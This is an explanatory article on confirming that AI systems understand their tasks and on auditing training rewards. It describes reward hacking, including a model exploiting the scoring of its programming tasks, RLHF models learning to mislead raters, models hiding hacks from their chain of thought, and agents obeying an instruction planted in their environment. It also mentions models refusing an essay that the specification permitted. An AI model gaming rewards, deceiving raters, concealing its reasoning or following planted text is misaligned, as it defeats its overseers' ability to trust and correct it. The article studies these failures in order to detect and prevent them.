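# Confirming that an AI system has understood its assigned task, and finding errors in how it was trained

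## What it means for an AI system to have understood its task

Developers of modern AI systems convey a task indirectly, by training the system with examples, ratings and scores, rather than programming it step by step. A system can do well on all of these and still have learned to do something other than what its developers wanted. Confirming that it has understood its task means finding out whether this has happened and, if so, whether the error lies in the instructions, the training or the system itself.

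In a hypothetical case, a software company has four thousand open support tickets. A manager tells a new AI assistant to reduce the backlog, and the engineers who train the assistant give it a point for every ticket it closes. Within weeks the backlog is nearly gone. Then customers begin writing back, because the assistant has been sending them a polite reply and closing their tickets without solving their problems.

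In this example, "the task" could mean several different things. The intended task is what the people responsible want done, including requirements they did not write down. The manager wants the customers' problems solved, so that fewer people have to wait. The stated task is the one given in the instructions or the written specification, which here is only to shrink the backlog. (A specification is a written account of how a system should behave, from a single prompt to a developer's full set of rules.) The learned task is the aim that best predicts what the trained system does, including in situations unlike its training. The assistant's learned task is to get tickets marked as closed.

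Defining the learned task by prediction leaves open what goes on inside the system. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, take a similar view of objectives in general. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that an objective need not have any obvious physical counterpart in the machine, as long as treating the machine as if it pursued that objective predicts its behaviour well. They also use older terms from DeepMind, in which the "ideal specification" is what the designer intended, the "design specification" is what the designer built, and the "revealed specification" is the resulting behaviour. These correspond closely but not exactly to the intended, stated and learned task. The design specification includes the reward and the training method as well as the words of the instruction, so it doesn't separate the manager's instruction from the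 engineers' translation of it into a point per closed ticket.

That step is one of four at which the tasks can diverge. The manager's instruction to "reduce the backlog" had already left out "by solving the problems", which a human support worker would have assumed automatically. In a brief, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that a designer can describe fairly precisely which tiles of a picture puzzle contain a traffic light, but that the nuances of many other tasks are hard to express in precise mathematical language.

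The instruction then had to be turned into a training signal, which is whatever tells a system during training which behaviour is better. Even a perfectly worded instruction would have gone wrong at this step, because the company's ticket software counts closures. Kenton and colleagues note that designers often have to use a stand-in that is easier to measure than the real aim, and that a reward can also contain bugs or omit details nobody thought of. Designers of a chess system don't need a stand-in, since winning is both the aim and easy to check. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well through a flaw in its reward instead of doing the intended task.

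Suppose the engineers now fix the reward so that the assistant earns a point only when the customer confirms that the problem is gone. If nearly all the training tickets came from people who had forgotten their passwords, the assistant could learn either to solve problems or to send a password-reset link, since both would earn about the same reward. A system that learns the wrong goal and pursues it competently in new situations shows goal misgeneralisation.

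The last gap is between training and use. A customer might write that the company has charged her twice and that her lawyer will be in touch. Nobody decided what the assistant should do with such a message, so it had no correct answer to learn. Kenton and colleagues count this as a separate form of misspecification and observe that it often happens because the designer never considered what situations the system would encounter.

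### How training conveys a task

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pretraining, they expose the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio; a language model practises predicting the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal about the world but has no particular job. During pretraining, the model behind the support assistant picks up what people ordinarily mean by a "resolved" complaint.

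Fine-tuning on examples continues the training on a smaller, more targeted collection, such as transcripts of good support staff at work. The model learns to produce what the staff would have written. In training on human preferences, people judge the model's own answers, and the training makes the kind they favour more likely. Bengio and colleagues class this as a form of reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever brought a high reward. The grader, which assigns the reward, may be a person, another model or a simple program such as the ticket counter. For mathematics and code, developers often use programs that can check an answer directly.

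An agent is a system that takes actions over many steps, usually with tools. It can search the ticket database, issue a refund or send an e-mail, whereas a plain chatbot can only write text about doing so. Many current models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before an answer or an action. If the assistant's chain of thought contains "the customer still cannot log in, but closing this will count", the engineers have learned something they could not have learned from the closed ticket alone.

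### Three signs that can be checked

For practical purposes, a system has understood its task to the extent that it can say what is wanted, acts accordingly in cases its training did not contain, and notices when it does not know what is wanted. We can check a support assistant for these abilities without settling philosophical questions about minds. The assistant would have to explain that closing a ticket without solving the problem is a failure, handle the double charge as the manager would want, and ask someone about the lawyer.

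Success on familiar cases doesn't establish any of this for certain. If the company tests its assistant on a thousand more forgotten passwords, an assistant that solves problems and one that only sends reset links will both get a perfect score. The test will not have included a request that the assistant had to interpret, or one where it should have stopped to ask.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a good exam result is evidence that a person has understood a concept, and why it may not be for a model. People misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who believes that a haiku has 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the error. Formally, let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations of a concept that people might hold, and *f*\* the correct one. A "keystone"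 is a minimal set of questions such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A person who passes the keystone has therefore understood the concept. A model's possible interpretations form another set, *F*ₗ. If the two sets are equal, the exam works for models too. But if *F*ₗ contains an interpretation that passes the keystone and goes wrong elsewhere, in a way no human's would, passing the exam doesn't show that the model has understood.

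They then tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. They failed a little over a quarter of the time when asked whether something was an example, where guessing would fail half the time. One of the models, GPT-4o, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme. These models are now old, and newer ones probably do better with rhyme schemes. But the argument about exams does not depend on the failure rate, and it applies directly to a system's account of its own task.

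In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on demonstrations that begin by restating the task. They then put the model into a recorded situation from a simulated household, but replaced the original task with putting two phones in the safe. The model restated the new task correctly, but placed the phone it was holding in a drawer, which was the recorded move for the old task.

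Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested the models without a task. They took situations from the middle of simulated household chores, science experiments and online shopping, replaced the task description with "xxxx", and told the models that they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol, the strongest of the five models, acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in the household situations, 36.7% in the science experiments and 94.6% in online shopping. In household situations that hinted at a next step, it acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% in those that left a choice open. Some of these actions may have been harmless looking around, since the researchers counted any action. But an agent that acts without a task can also look competent when it has one, as long as the obvious next step happens to be the right one.

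The proposed explanation is that a model can learn either of two rules from the same demonstration. A recorded purchase in the shop simulation fits "check the product against the request, then buy" and "buy once all the options are selected" equally well. The support transcripts have the same weakness. If staff always closed the ticket after sending a reply, a model can learn to close a ticket whenever it has sent a reply.

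A system can also understand most of a task but not all of it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) lists partial understanding as a distinct type of failure in long tasks, in which the agent gets the main aim but drops an "except" or an "only if". If such an agent is told to close all tickets older than a year except those from hospitals, it closes the hospitals' tickets too. The log looks fine for a long time because most of the closures are correct, and the damage may be hard to undo by the time anyone notices. Tests of the second sign therefore have to cover the exceptions as well as the main aim.

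The third sign, noticing when one does not know, is hard to measure fairly because a system that refuses everything would look careful. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with pairs of tasks that are identical except for one change, which makes it wrong to go ahead with the second task. For the support assistant, a pair might be "close Mr Miller's duplicate ticket" in a database with one Mr Miller and the same request in a database with two. An agent gets credit only if it acts in the first case and holds back in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

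Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 17 models tested, got both halves right in 59.5% of the 263 pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Some agents objected only after acting. One cancelled a customer's flight and only then found that it could not make the new booking. The score doesn't measure task understanding alone, since some pairs depend on a broken tool or a risk that emerges during the task. More importantly, a model's skill at completing tasks was a poor predictor of its skill at holding back, so the third sign can't be inferred from a good record on the second.

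A system's failures should be interpreted as cautiously as its successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a given occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the question's wording confused her, and a model may fail because of the prompt's format or a limit on the length of its answer. An assistant that mishandles the double charge once may have misread its task, or it may have lost the customer's first message because the conversation had grown too long.

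### Understanding, willingness and ability

An assistant could understand that the manager wants problems solved and still leave them unsolved. It might have no access to the billing system, or training might have led it to give more weight to closures than to the manager's wishes. Understanding a task, being able to do it and being willing to do it are separate matters, and researchers took some time to distinguish them.

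In the best-known early attempt, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant who buys apples to please his employer, believing that the employer likes them, is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. This definition covers only motives and leaves knowledge and ability as a separate problem.

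Kenton and colleagues discussed this in 2021 as the "intent-competence" decomposition, in which one first gets an agent that intends to do what a human wants, then makes it competent at carrying out its intentions. The remaining errors would then be honest mistakes, which is the appeal of this approach. They compared it with a "define-optimize" decomposition, in which one first writes down an objective that captures what people want, then trains the system to achieve it. The ticket assistant shows how that goes wrong, since the training worked but the objective was bad. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that intent was difficult too. Nobody knew how to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to be "trying" to do something, and asking the system would not be enough, because one would not know whether to trust the answer.

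The intent-competence split is too coarse for checking whether a system has understood its task. It groups the assistant who buys apples by mistake with the assistant who cannot find the shop, although the first needs better information about what his employer wants and the second needs a map. It helps to treat inability separately and to divide the remaining bad actions into misunderstanding and disregard. A misunderstanding is a bad action that a system takes without knowing that it goes against what was wanted, and disregard is a bad action that it takes despite knowing this. If the support assistant has never had any sign that a closed ticket and a solved problem differ, closing unsolved tickets is a misunderstanding. If it has registered the difference and closes them anyway for the points, that is disregard, even though the ticket log looks the same in both cases.

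*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, draws the line differently. It distinguishes "misalignment", in which a system knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend, from "mistakes", in which the system does not know it is causing harm. It uses "know" broadly, to cover anything present in the system or its training process, so a faulty reward is enough. Its example of a mistake is a system that tells a joke about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral. By this definition, the ticket assistant is misaligned even if nothing inside it represents the difference between closed and solved, because the cause lies in its training. The definition makes sense for deciding which safety measures a developer needs, but it is less useful to an engineer who has to choose between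 rewriting the instructions and worrying about a system that read them correctly and ignored them.

*No More, No Less* (2026) found only a weak link between how capable an agent was and how well it kept to what the user had asked. It tested command-line agents in environments that contained both a useful hint and an extra instruction the user had never given. GPT-5.5 was the most capable agent but kept to the task comparatively poorly, while Claude Opus 4.7 did nearly as well at keeping to the task as it did on capability. In one example, three agents came across a planted line about saving the computer's kernel version to a file. Claude Opus 4.7 ignored it because it did not come from the user, and the other two obeyed. One of those two had noted the line as a further requirement of the job, which looks more like a misunderstanding about whose requests count than like disregard for what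 the user asked.

These distinctions suggest an order of work. Engineers first look for faults in the training signal, including contradictions, because if training rewards the assistant for unsolved tickets, questioning it won't fix the problem. Once the signal is sound, they still have to ask whether their training cases fit some other task equally well, and which training method would best convey the task they mean. Then they can question the system itself by having it restate the task, raise its own doubts and lay out a plan. Its answers help them build test cases in which two readings of the task require different behaviour. If the system's behaviour is inconclusive, they can examine the model's internals and its training data. Whether a particular bad action came from misunderstanding or disregard is best left until last, since the answer may depend on findings from all the earlier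 steps.

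## Errors and contradictions in what training rewards

If a reward has a flaw, effective training makes matters worse, because the system gets better at exploiting it. The support assistant that closes unsolved tickets is a simple case of reward hacking. Reward tampering is a more drastic version, in which the system interferes with the machinery that produces the reward, such as a sensor or the memory that stores the score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking. Tampering and simpler reward hacking look alike to somebody checking a training signal, because in both cases the score rises while the task stays undone.

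Many of these failures, but not all, start with a poor choice of what to measure. Raters can be wrong, training can apply a sensible penalty to the wrong text, the rules for rating can conflict, and a designer can be mistaken about what the system's actions do. These faults show up in different ways, so engineers need different checks to find them.

### Rewarding a stand-in for the goal

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, in which OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, not for completing it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong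 way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, which gives an agent some reward on the way to a goal it would rarely reach by chance. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". In potential-based shaping, a designer assigns every position *s* a number Φ(*s*), such as the distance covered along the course, and rewards a move from *s* to *s*′ with γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). The factor γ, usually just under 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the shaping rewards along any route add up to Φ at the end minus Φ at the start, so a boat that returns to where it began gets no net reward from them, unlike the boat in the lagoon, which got reward from the targets on every lap.

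Engineers could have caught this before training by driving two races themselves, one to the finish and one in circles, and comparing the scores, but someone would have had to think of driving in circles. It takes less imagination to record a second quantity that the reward leaves out, such as the share of races finished or, for the support assistant, the share of customers who write back within a week. An unexpectedly high score is also a reason to watch the recording. The problem also occurs outside video games. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later caught OpenAI's o3 exploiting the scoring of its programming tasks.

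### When a stand-in is safe

Designers can rarely avoid stand-ins altogether, so it would help to know which ones are safe. Skalse and colleagues worked this out formally. Let a policy π be a rule for choosing actions, let *J*₁(π) be the total reward that the policy can expect under the true reward, and let *J*₂(π) be the same total under the stand-in. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

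*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In that case, a system that moves from π′ to π improves its score but does worse at the real task. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are "unhackable", meaning that a change of policy that raises the stand-in reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two rooms cleaned. If the reward omits only the kitchen, the robot never scores higher for a choice of rooms the owner values less. Small differences in value can matter too. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward that counts each as 1 is still safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the robot scores 2 for cleaning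 the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen.

Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose the reward omits the kitchen and the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom on half its rounds, scores 0.5 on average and is worth 1.5, so the reward again ranks the less valuable robot higher.

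The main theorem generalises this. It assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, that more than one action is available, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the set of possible policies contains an open set, meaning roughly that behaviour can vary a little in every direction, then two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is constant. A useful stand-in that ranks policies differently from the true reward is therefore always hackable. This remains true if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets still contain an open set.

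A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all pairs of states and actions, of the reward for each pair times how often the policy visits it, with later visits counting less. Each reward function therefore has a single direction of change in the visit counts that increases expected reward fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other.

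The result is more encouraging for a finite list of policies, where a non-constant, unhackable stand-in with a different ranking always exists if the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition, which the original theorem had left out. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so two rewards that both vary must either agree completely or reverse each other. Language models are closer to the discouraging case than to the finite one, because they choose each word with some probability and training adjusts these probabilities smoothly.

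This result is easy to overstate, because "hackable" means only that some change in behaviour would raise the reward while making the outcome worse, and training may never find that change. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts changes that would lower the reward while making the outcome better. Skalse and colleagues remark that a dishwashing robot's reward might undervalue solving climate change, but that this is no concern because the robot is very unlikely to do so while learning to wash dishes. They accept that their definition is arguably too strict, and recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

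A definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, quoted in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), is closer to what an engineer would worry about. It starts from a reference policy, such as the behaviour of a company's existing support staff, and applies only to stand-ins that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a stand-in is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, the ticket counter is hackable if the fully trained assistant helps customers less than the staff did.

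### Raters who reward what convinces them

Many tasks have no automatic measure of success, such as a ticket count or game score. For these, developers ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists two assumptions behind this approach: that raters recognise good work, and that the reward model represents their preferences faithfully. If the first assumption is false, training teaches the system to give answers that look right to raters, whether or not they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists sycophancy (pandering to the user) and answers whose correctness is hard to judge among the known results.

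In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much approval can differ from correctness under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, which they could test on cases of their own. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could compare approval with correctness before and after training.

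The researchers used ordinary rewards and did nothing to encourage deception. For the questions, they tried a general reward model trained on public votes between chatbots and another trained on judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, they first watched how the students checked code and found that the students wrote 2.4 simple tests on average. They therefore gave a point for passing the two simplest benchmark tests for each problem, out of an average of 34.

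In all three set-ups approval rose substantially, while correctness barely changed.

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Approval of wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

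An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing when there are two answers to choose from. The reward model with this error rate was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, so its training data should have been better. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and build consistent arguments around wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

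The models were small, at about seven billion parameters each, and stronger ones would get more of these questions right. But developers also give stronger models harder work, and raters don't get proportionally more time to check it. The experiment's warning still seems to apply to stronger models, because the risk depends on whether raters can verify an answer in the time available.

To detect this fault, a developer needs to know which answers are correct in at least a sample of cases. Experts without a time limit can regrade a few hundred answers from before and after training. If the raters' approval has risen and the experts' marks have not, training has taught the model to persuade raters. Adding more raters under the same time limit would not reveal this, because the new raters would miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on the model's internal activity.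 It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the model in their study.

### A penalty on the wrong text

A correct judgement can still do damage if training applies it to the wrong thing. For instance, a penalty for taking shortcuts is meant to discourage cheating. If training also applies the penalty to the model's chain of thought, the model can reduce it either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

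Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates what happens when training acts on the chain of thought. Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

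If we treat the 26% as growth in the number of hacks, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. By this rough estimate, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. An engineer who searched the reasoning for words like "cheat" would have seen a decline of more than half and wrongly concluded that the model was cheating less.

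Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. The hack-related wording stayed roughly constant there, so direct pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. Models can also leave hacking out of their reasoning for other reasons. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models with a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting behaviour. The models learned to hack the reward while writing as though they were really solving the problem. So a chain of thought with no sign of hacking is only weak evidence that the reward signal is free of errors, even if nobody has trained on the chain of thought directly.

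This fault lies in how the training code routes text, so engineers can test for it as they would test other software. For every reward and penalty, they can record which text the grader reads and which text the resulting update changes. They can then give the grader pairs of transcripts with identical actions and answers but different reasoning. If the scores differ, the grader is reading the reasoning. Engineers should count shortcuts by checking what the system did, such as whether it edited a test file, and not rely on what it wrote alone.

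### Raters and rules that conflict

In the errors described so far, training consistently rewards one kind of behavior, even if it is the wrong one. Inconsistent training rewards incompatible behaviors. Suppose a customer says the company charged her twice. Six in ten raters prefer an answer in which the assistant refunds the money at once, and the rest prefer one in which it asks the billing team to check first. Each group is following a reasonable rule, but the company has never decided which rule applies.

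Reward models commonly turn such choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

A probability of 0.6 gives a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, which turns the split between the raters into a modest advantage for A.

Training then increases the expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If A and B start equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds of A become e^(0.405/0.1), or 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1. The assistant now gives answer A about 98% of the time and the billing check, which four in ten raters wanted, about 2% of the time.

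The penalty's weight determines how much training magnifies a majority. The table shows the share of A after training, again starting from equal odds.

| Raters preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | over 99.9% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1, and even then the customer's refund would depend on chance. Averaging their ratings can't resolve a disagreement about the rule, and the minority may well be right, for instance if only those raters have worked in billing.

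Conflicting preferences can also cancel out. If one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these rankings best when all three answers get equal rewards, so training on them favors none of the answers, even though each rater had a firm opinion.

None of this shows up in the reward, because 60% could also mean that every rater found the two options nearly equal. To tell the difference, a developer has to record who gave each rating and show some pairs to the same person twice. Raters who contradict themselves are unsure or careless, while those who repeat their own judgement but disagree with their colleagues are applying a different rule. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most of the major papers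 on human feedback gave no statistics on agreement between raters in their methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update from that November, warns that feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

One response is to write the rules down. Several developers now have long specifications for their models' behaviour, which AI graders can use to score answers in training. But a specification may contain the same conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts on a large scale.

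They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. They also made versions in which the user strongly favours one of the two values. In one request, somebody due to present to the board in half an hour wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. An assistant can hardly follow this instruction and also protect the business from a bad decision.

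Filtering left more than 410,000 requests. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each of the two values. Disagreement on a request was the standard deviation of these scores across models, using whichever value had the larger deviation. In a more varied subset of 300,000 requests, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

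Disagreement between models helped reveal faults in OpenAI's Model Spec. Zhang and colleagues had three AI judges compare five OpenAI models' answers with the version published at the time. All five answers failed to comply for 1.1% of requests in a random sample, 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly, and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. If five models try different approaches and every one breaks a rule, there may be no approach that satisfies all the rules.

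Some of these cases were contradictions. The specification required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid helping with harm, but it didn't settle what to do about information that has both research uses and risks, so a model broke one of the principles whether it answered or refused. In other cases the wording was too open to interpretation. Models took opposite positions on charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, and the judges found that both broke the rule to keep an objective point of view.

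The judges also disagreed with one another. On average, they agreed on about 72% of the verdicts. They flagged about 40% of answers as problematic, and judges who flagged at random at that rate would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the judges' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, which gives (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because everything in it was true, and another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate.

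If a developer uses such judges as graders, their disagreement enters training just as the support raters' did, and a small majority for one reading can turn into a nearly fixed habit that nobody chose. The percentages don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the requests were designed to force a conflict. Looking for disagreement between models also misses faults when they all respond the same way. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the judges read as a violation of the specification's instruction to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Developers therefore also need to test the specification directly, by taking pairs of rules and writing cases in which both apply.

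### A designer who is wrong about the environment

A designer can also know exactly what she wants, express it consistently and still reward the wrong thing because she is mistaken about how the world works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe outcome but confuses the two switches, so she rewards pressing the wrong one and the robot ends up in the unsafe state.

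The framework describes the environment both as the human imagines it and as the robot actually faces it. It represents the human's wishes separately from the reward, as a set of expectations about how often the robot should visit certain states. For example, "never go there" sets a state's visit frequency to zero. A reward is "human-sufficient" if every policy the human thinks the robot might adopt would meet her expectations in the environment she imagines. The reward is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the robot's environment fails to meet her expectations.

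In the two-switch example, any reward that looks right to the supervisor leads to the unsafe state. A reward that leads to the safe state looks wrong to her because she believes it favours the dangerous switch. Her reward does not carry over from one environment to the other, though her expectations do. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that searching for the one "true" reward in the human's mind makes little sense here.

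The impossibility depends on the reward being attached to actions. The robot takes no action in the end states, so the supervisor can only reward pressing a switch. If she could reward arrival in the safe state, a robot that knew the wiring would press the correct switch despite her confusion. This is a good practical reason to reward outcomes instead of the steps that supposedly lead to them. Suppose the support company's engineers give a point for every billing complaint that the assistant marks "escalated", believing that this sends it to the billing team. If the label actually archives the ticket, better training will make the assistant archive more complaints. The engineers could avoid this problem by giving a point for each complaint that the billing team receives.

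Simulators can introduce the same kind of mistake even when no one holds an explicit false belief. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines "exploitation" as one policy being better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. This mirrors the definition of reward hacking, with two descriptions of how the environment responds in place of two rewards. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. For a finite list of policies, the conditions that guarantee a safe stand-in reward don't guarantee a safe simulator. A simulator can meet a looser standard, which tolerates small reversals, if the system plans only a limited number of steps ahead.

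To find such errors, engineers can ask the designer to predict what a few specific actions will do, then carry out those actions in the real environment or a faithful copy. In the switch example, pressing the switch once would have revealed the error. Reading the reward code won't help, because the code matches what the designer intended.

### Auditing the signal before a long run

These checks take few resources compared with a long training run, and most need only the grader and a few hundred cases. The audit starts with solutions whose quality the engineers already know. For the support assistant, they might collect fifty tickets that staff handled well and fifty that they handled badly, then score them all with the exact code that will run in training. If a bad solution outscores a good one for the same kind of ticket, the engineers have caught, before the system can exploit it, a reversal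 of the sort that Skalse and colleagues define.

The bad examples should include some that look good, such as a polite reply that closes the ticket without solving the problem, or a confident explanation that cites an invented policy. If a grader has only been shown to reject rude or empty replies, that is weak evidence that it works. The engineers can also vary one feature at a time, such as length, tone or the written reasoning, while keeping the quality constant, and see whether the score changes. This would reveal any penalty on the chain of thought.

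Next, at least two raters or AI graders should score the same cases independently. The engineers measure agreement separately for each type of case, using a statistic that corrects for chance, such as kappa. An overall figure can hide that raters agree about forgotten passwords but disagree about refunds. Where raters consistently apply different rules, someone with the authority to decide should choose one, and the raters should rescore the affected cases. Until then, it is safer to leave those cases out than to settle them by majority vote.

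The engineers then run a short pilot and read the highest-scoring results in full, including the actions as well as the final answers. Random samples are less informative because training moves the system towards high scores, and a flaw may affect only a few cases at first. The engineers should repeat this check during the long training run. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the stand-in reward and the true reward rose together for a while, until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the stand-in kept rising. In tests by Pan and colleagues, hand-made stand-ins led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

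If an unwanted habit appears, it helps to know which part of the training signal caused it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a method for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The support company might use it to work out how much of a rise in hasty closures came from the point per ticket and how much from raters who like short replies.

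The last step is to compare the reward with the marks of a separate grader not used in training. This grader can be slow and expensive because it only has to mark a sample, but it must not share the training grader's weaknesses. The support company could phone fifty customers to ask whether their problem is solved, and a programming task could use a large set of hidden tests. The engineers should mark the starting model's answers the same way to get a baseline. If the separate grader's marks fall below that baseline while the reward is still rising, they should stop the run and fix the reward before training further.

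## When correct training still fits more than one task

Suppose the support company has finished its audit and every reward is now correct, but nearly all the training tickets still come from people who forgot their passwords. Goal misgeneralisation can begin with a training set like this.

On these tickets, solving the customer's problem and sending everybody a reset link earn the same points. Training changes the system only in response to the points, so it doesn't favour either aim. The difference appears only after training, when a customer writes about a double charge.

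Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the general case as two settings of the same network that both score well on the training data but behave differently on new data. Training may produce either one, depending partly on chance, such as the network's random starting values, and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a given network and training method to find some kinds of solution more easily than others.

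A tie in reward doesn't make the two aims equally likely to win. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed a simplified system that follows policy *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, while training makes small, continuous adjustments that increase the average reward *J*. If policies 1 and 2 both earn the highest reward *r*\*, the logarithm of *w*₁/*w*₂ changes at the rate

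(*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*r*\* − *J*).

This is positive whenever policy 1 is ahead and the system still sometimes follows a worse policy. An assistant that starts by sending links slightly more often than it investigates will therefore drift further towards sending links, even though investigating earns just as much reward. The model assumes the policies stay fixed, but real training changes them.

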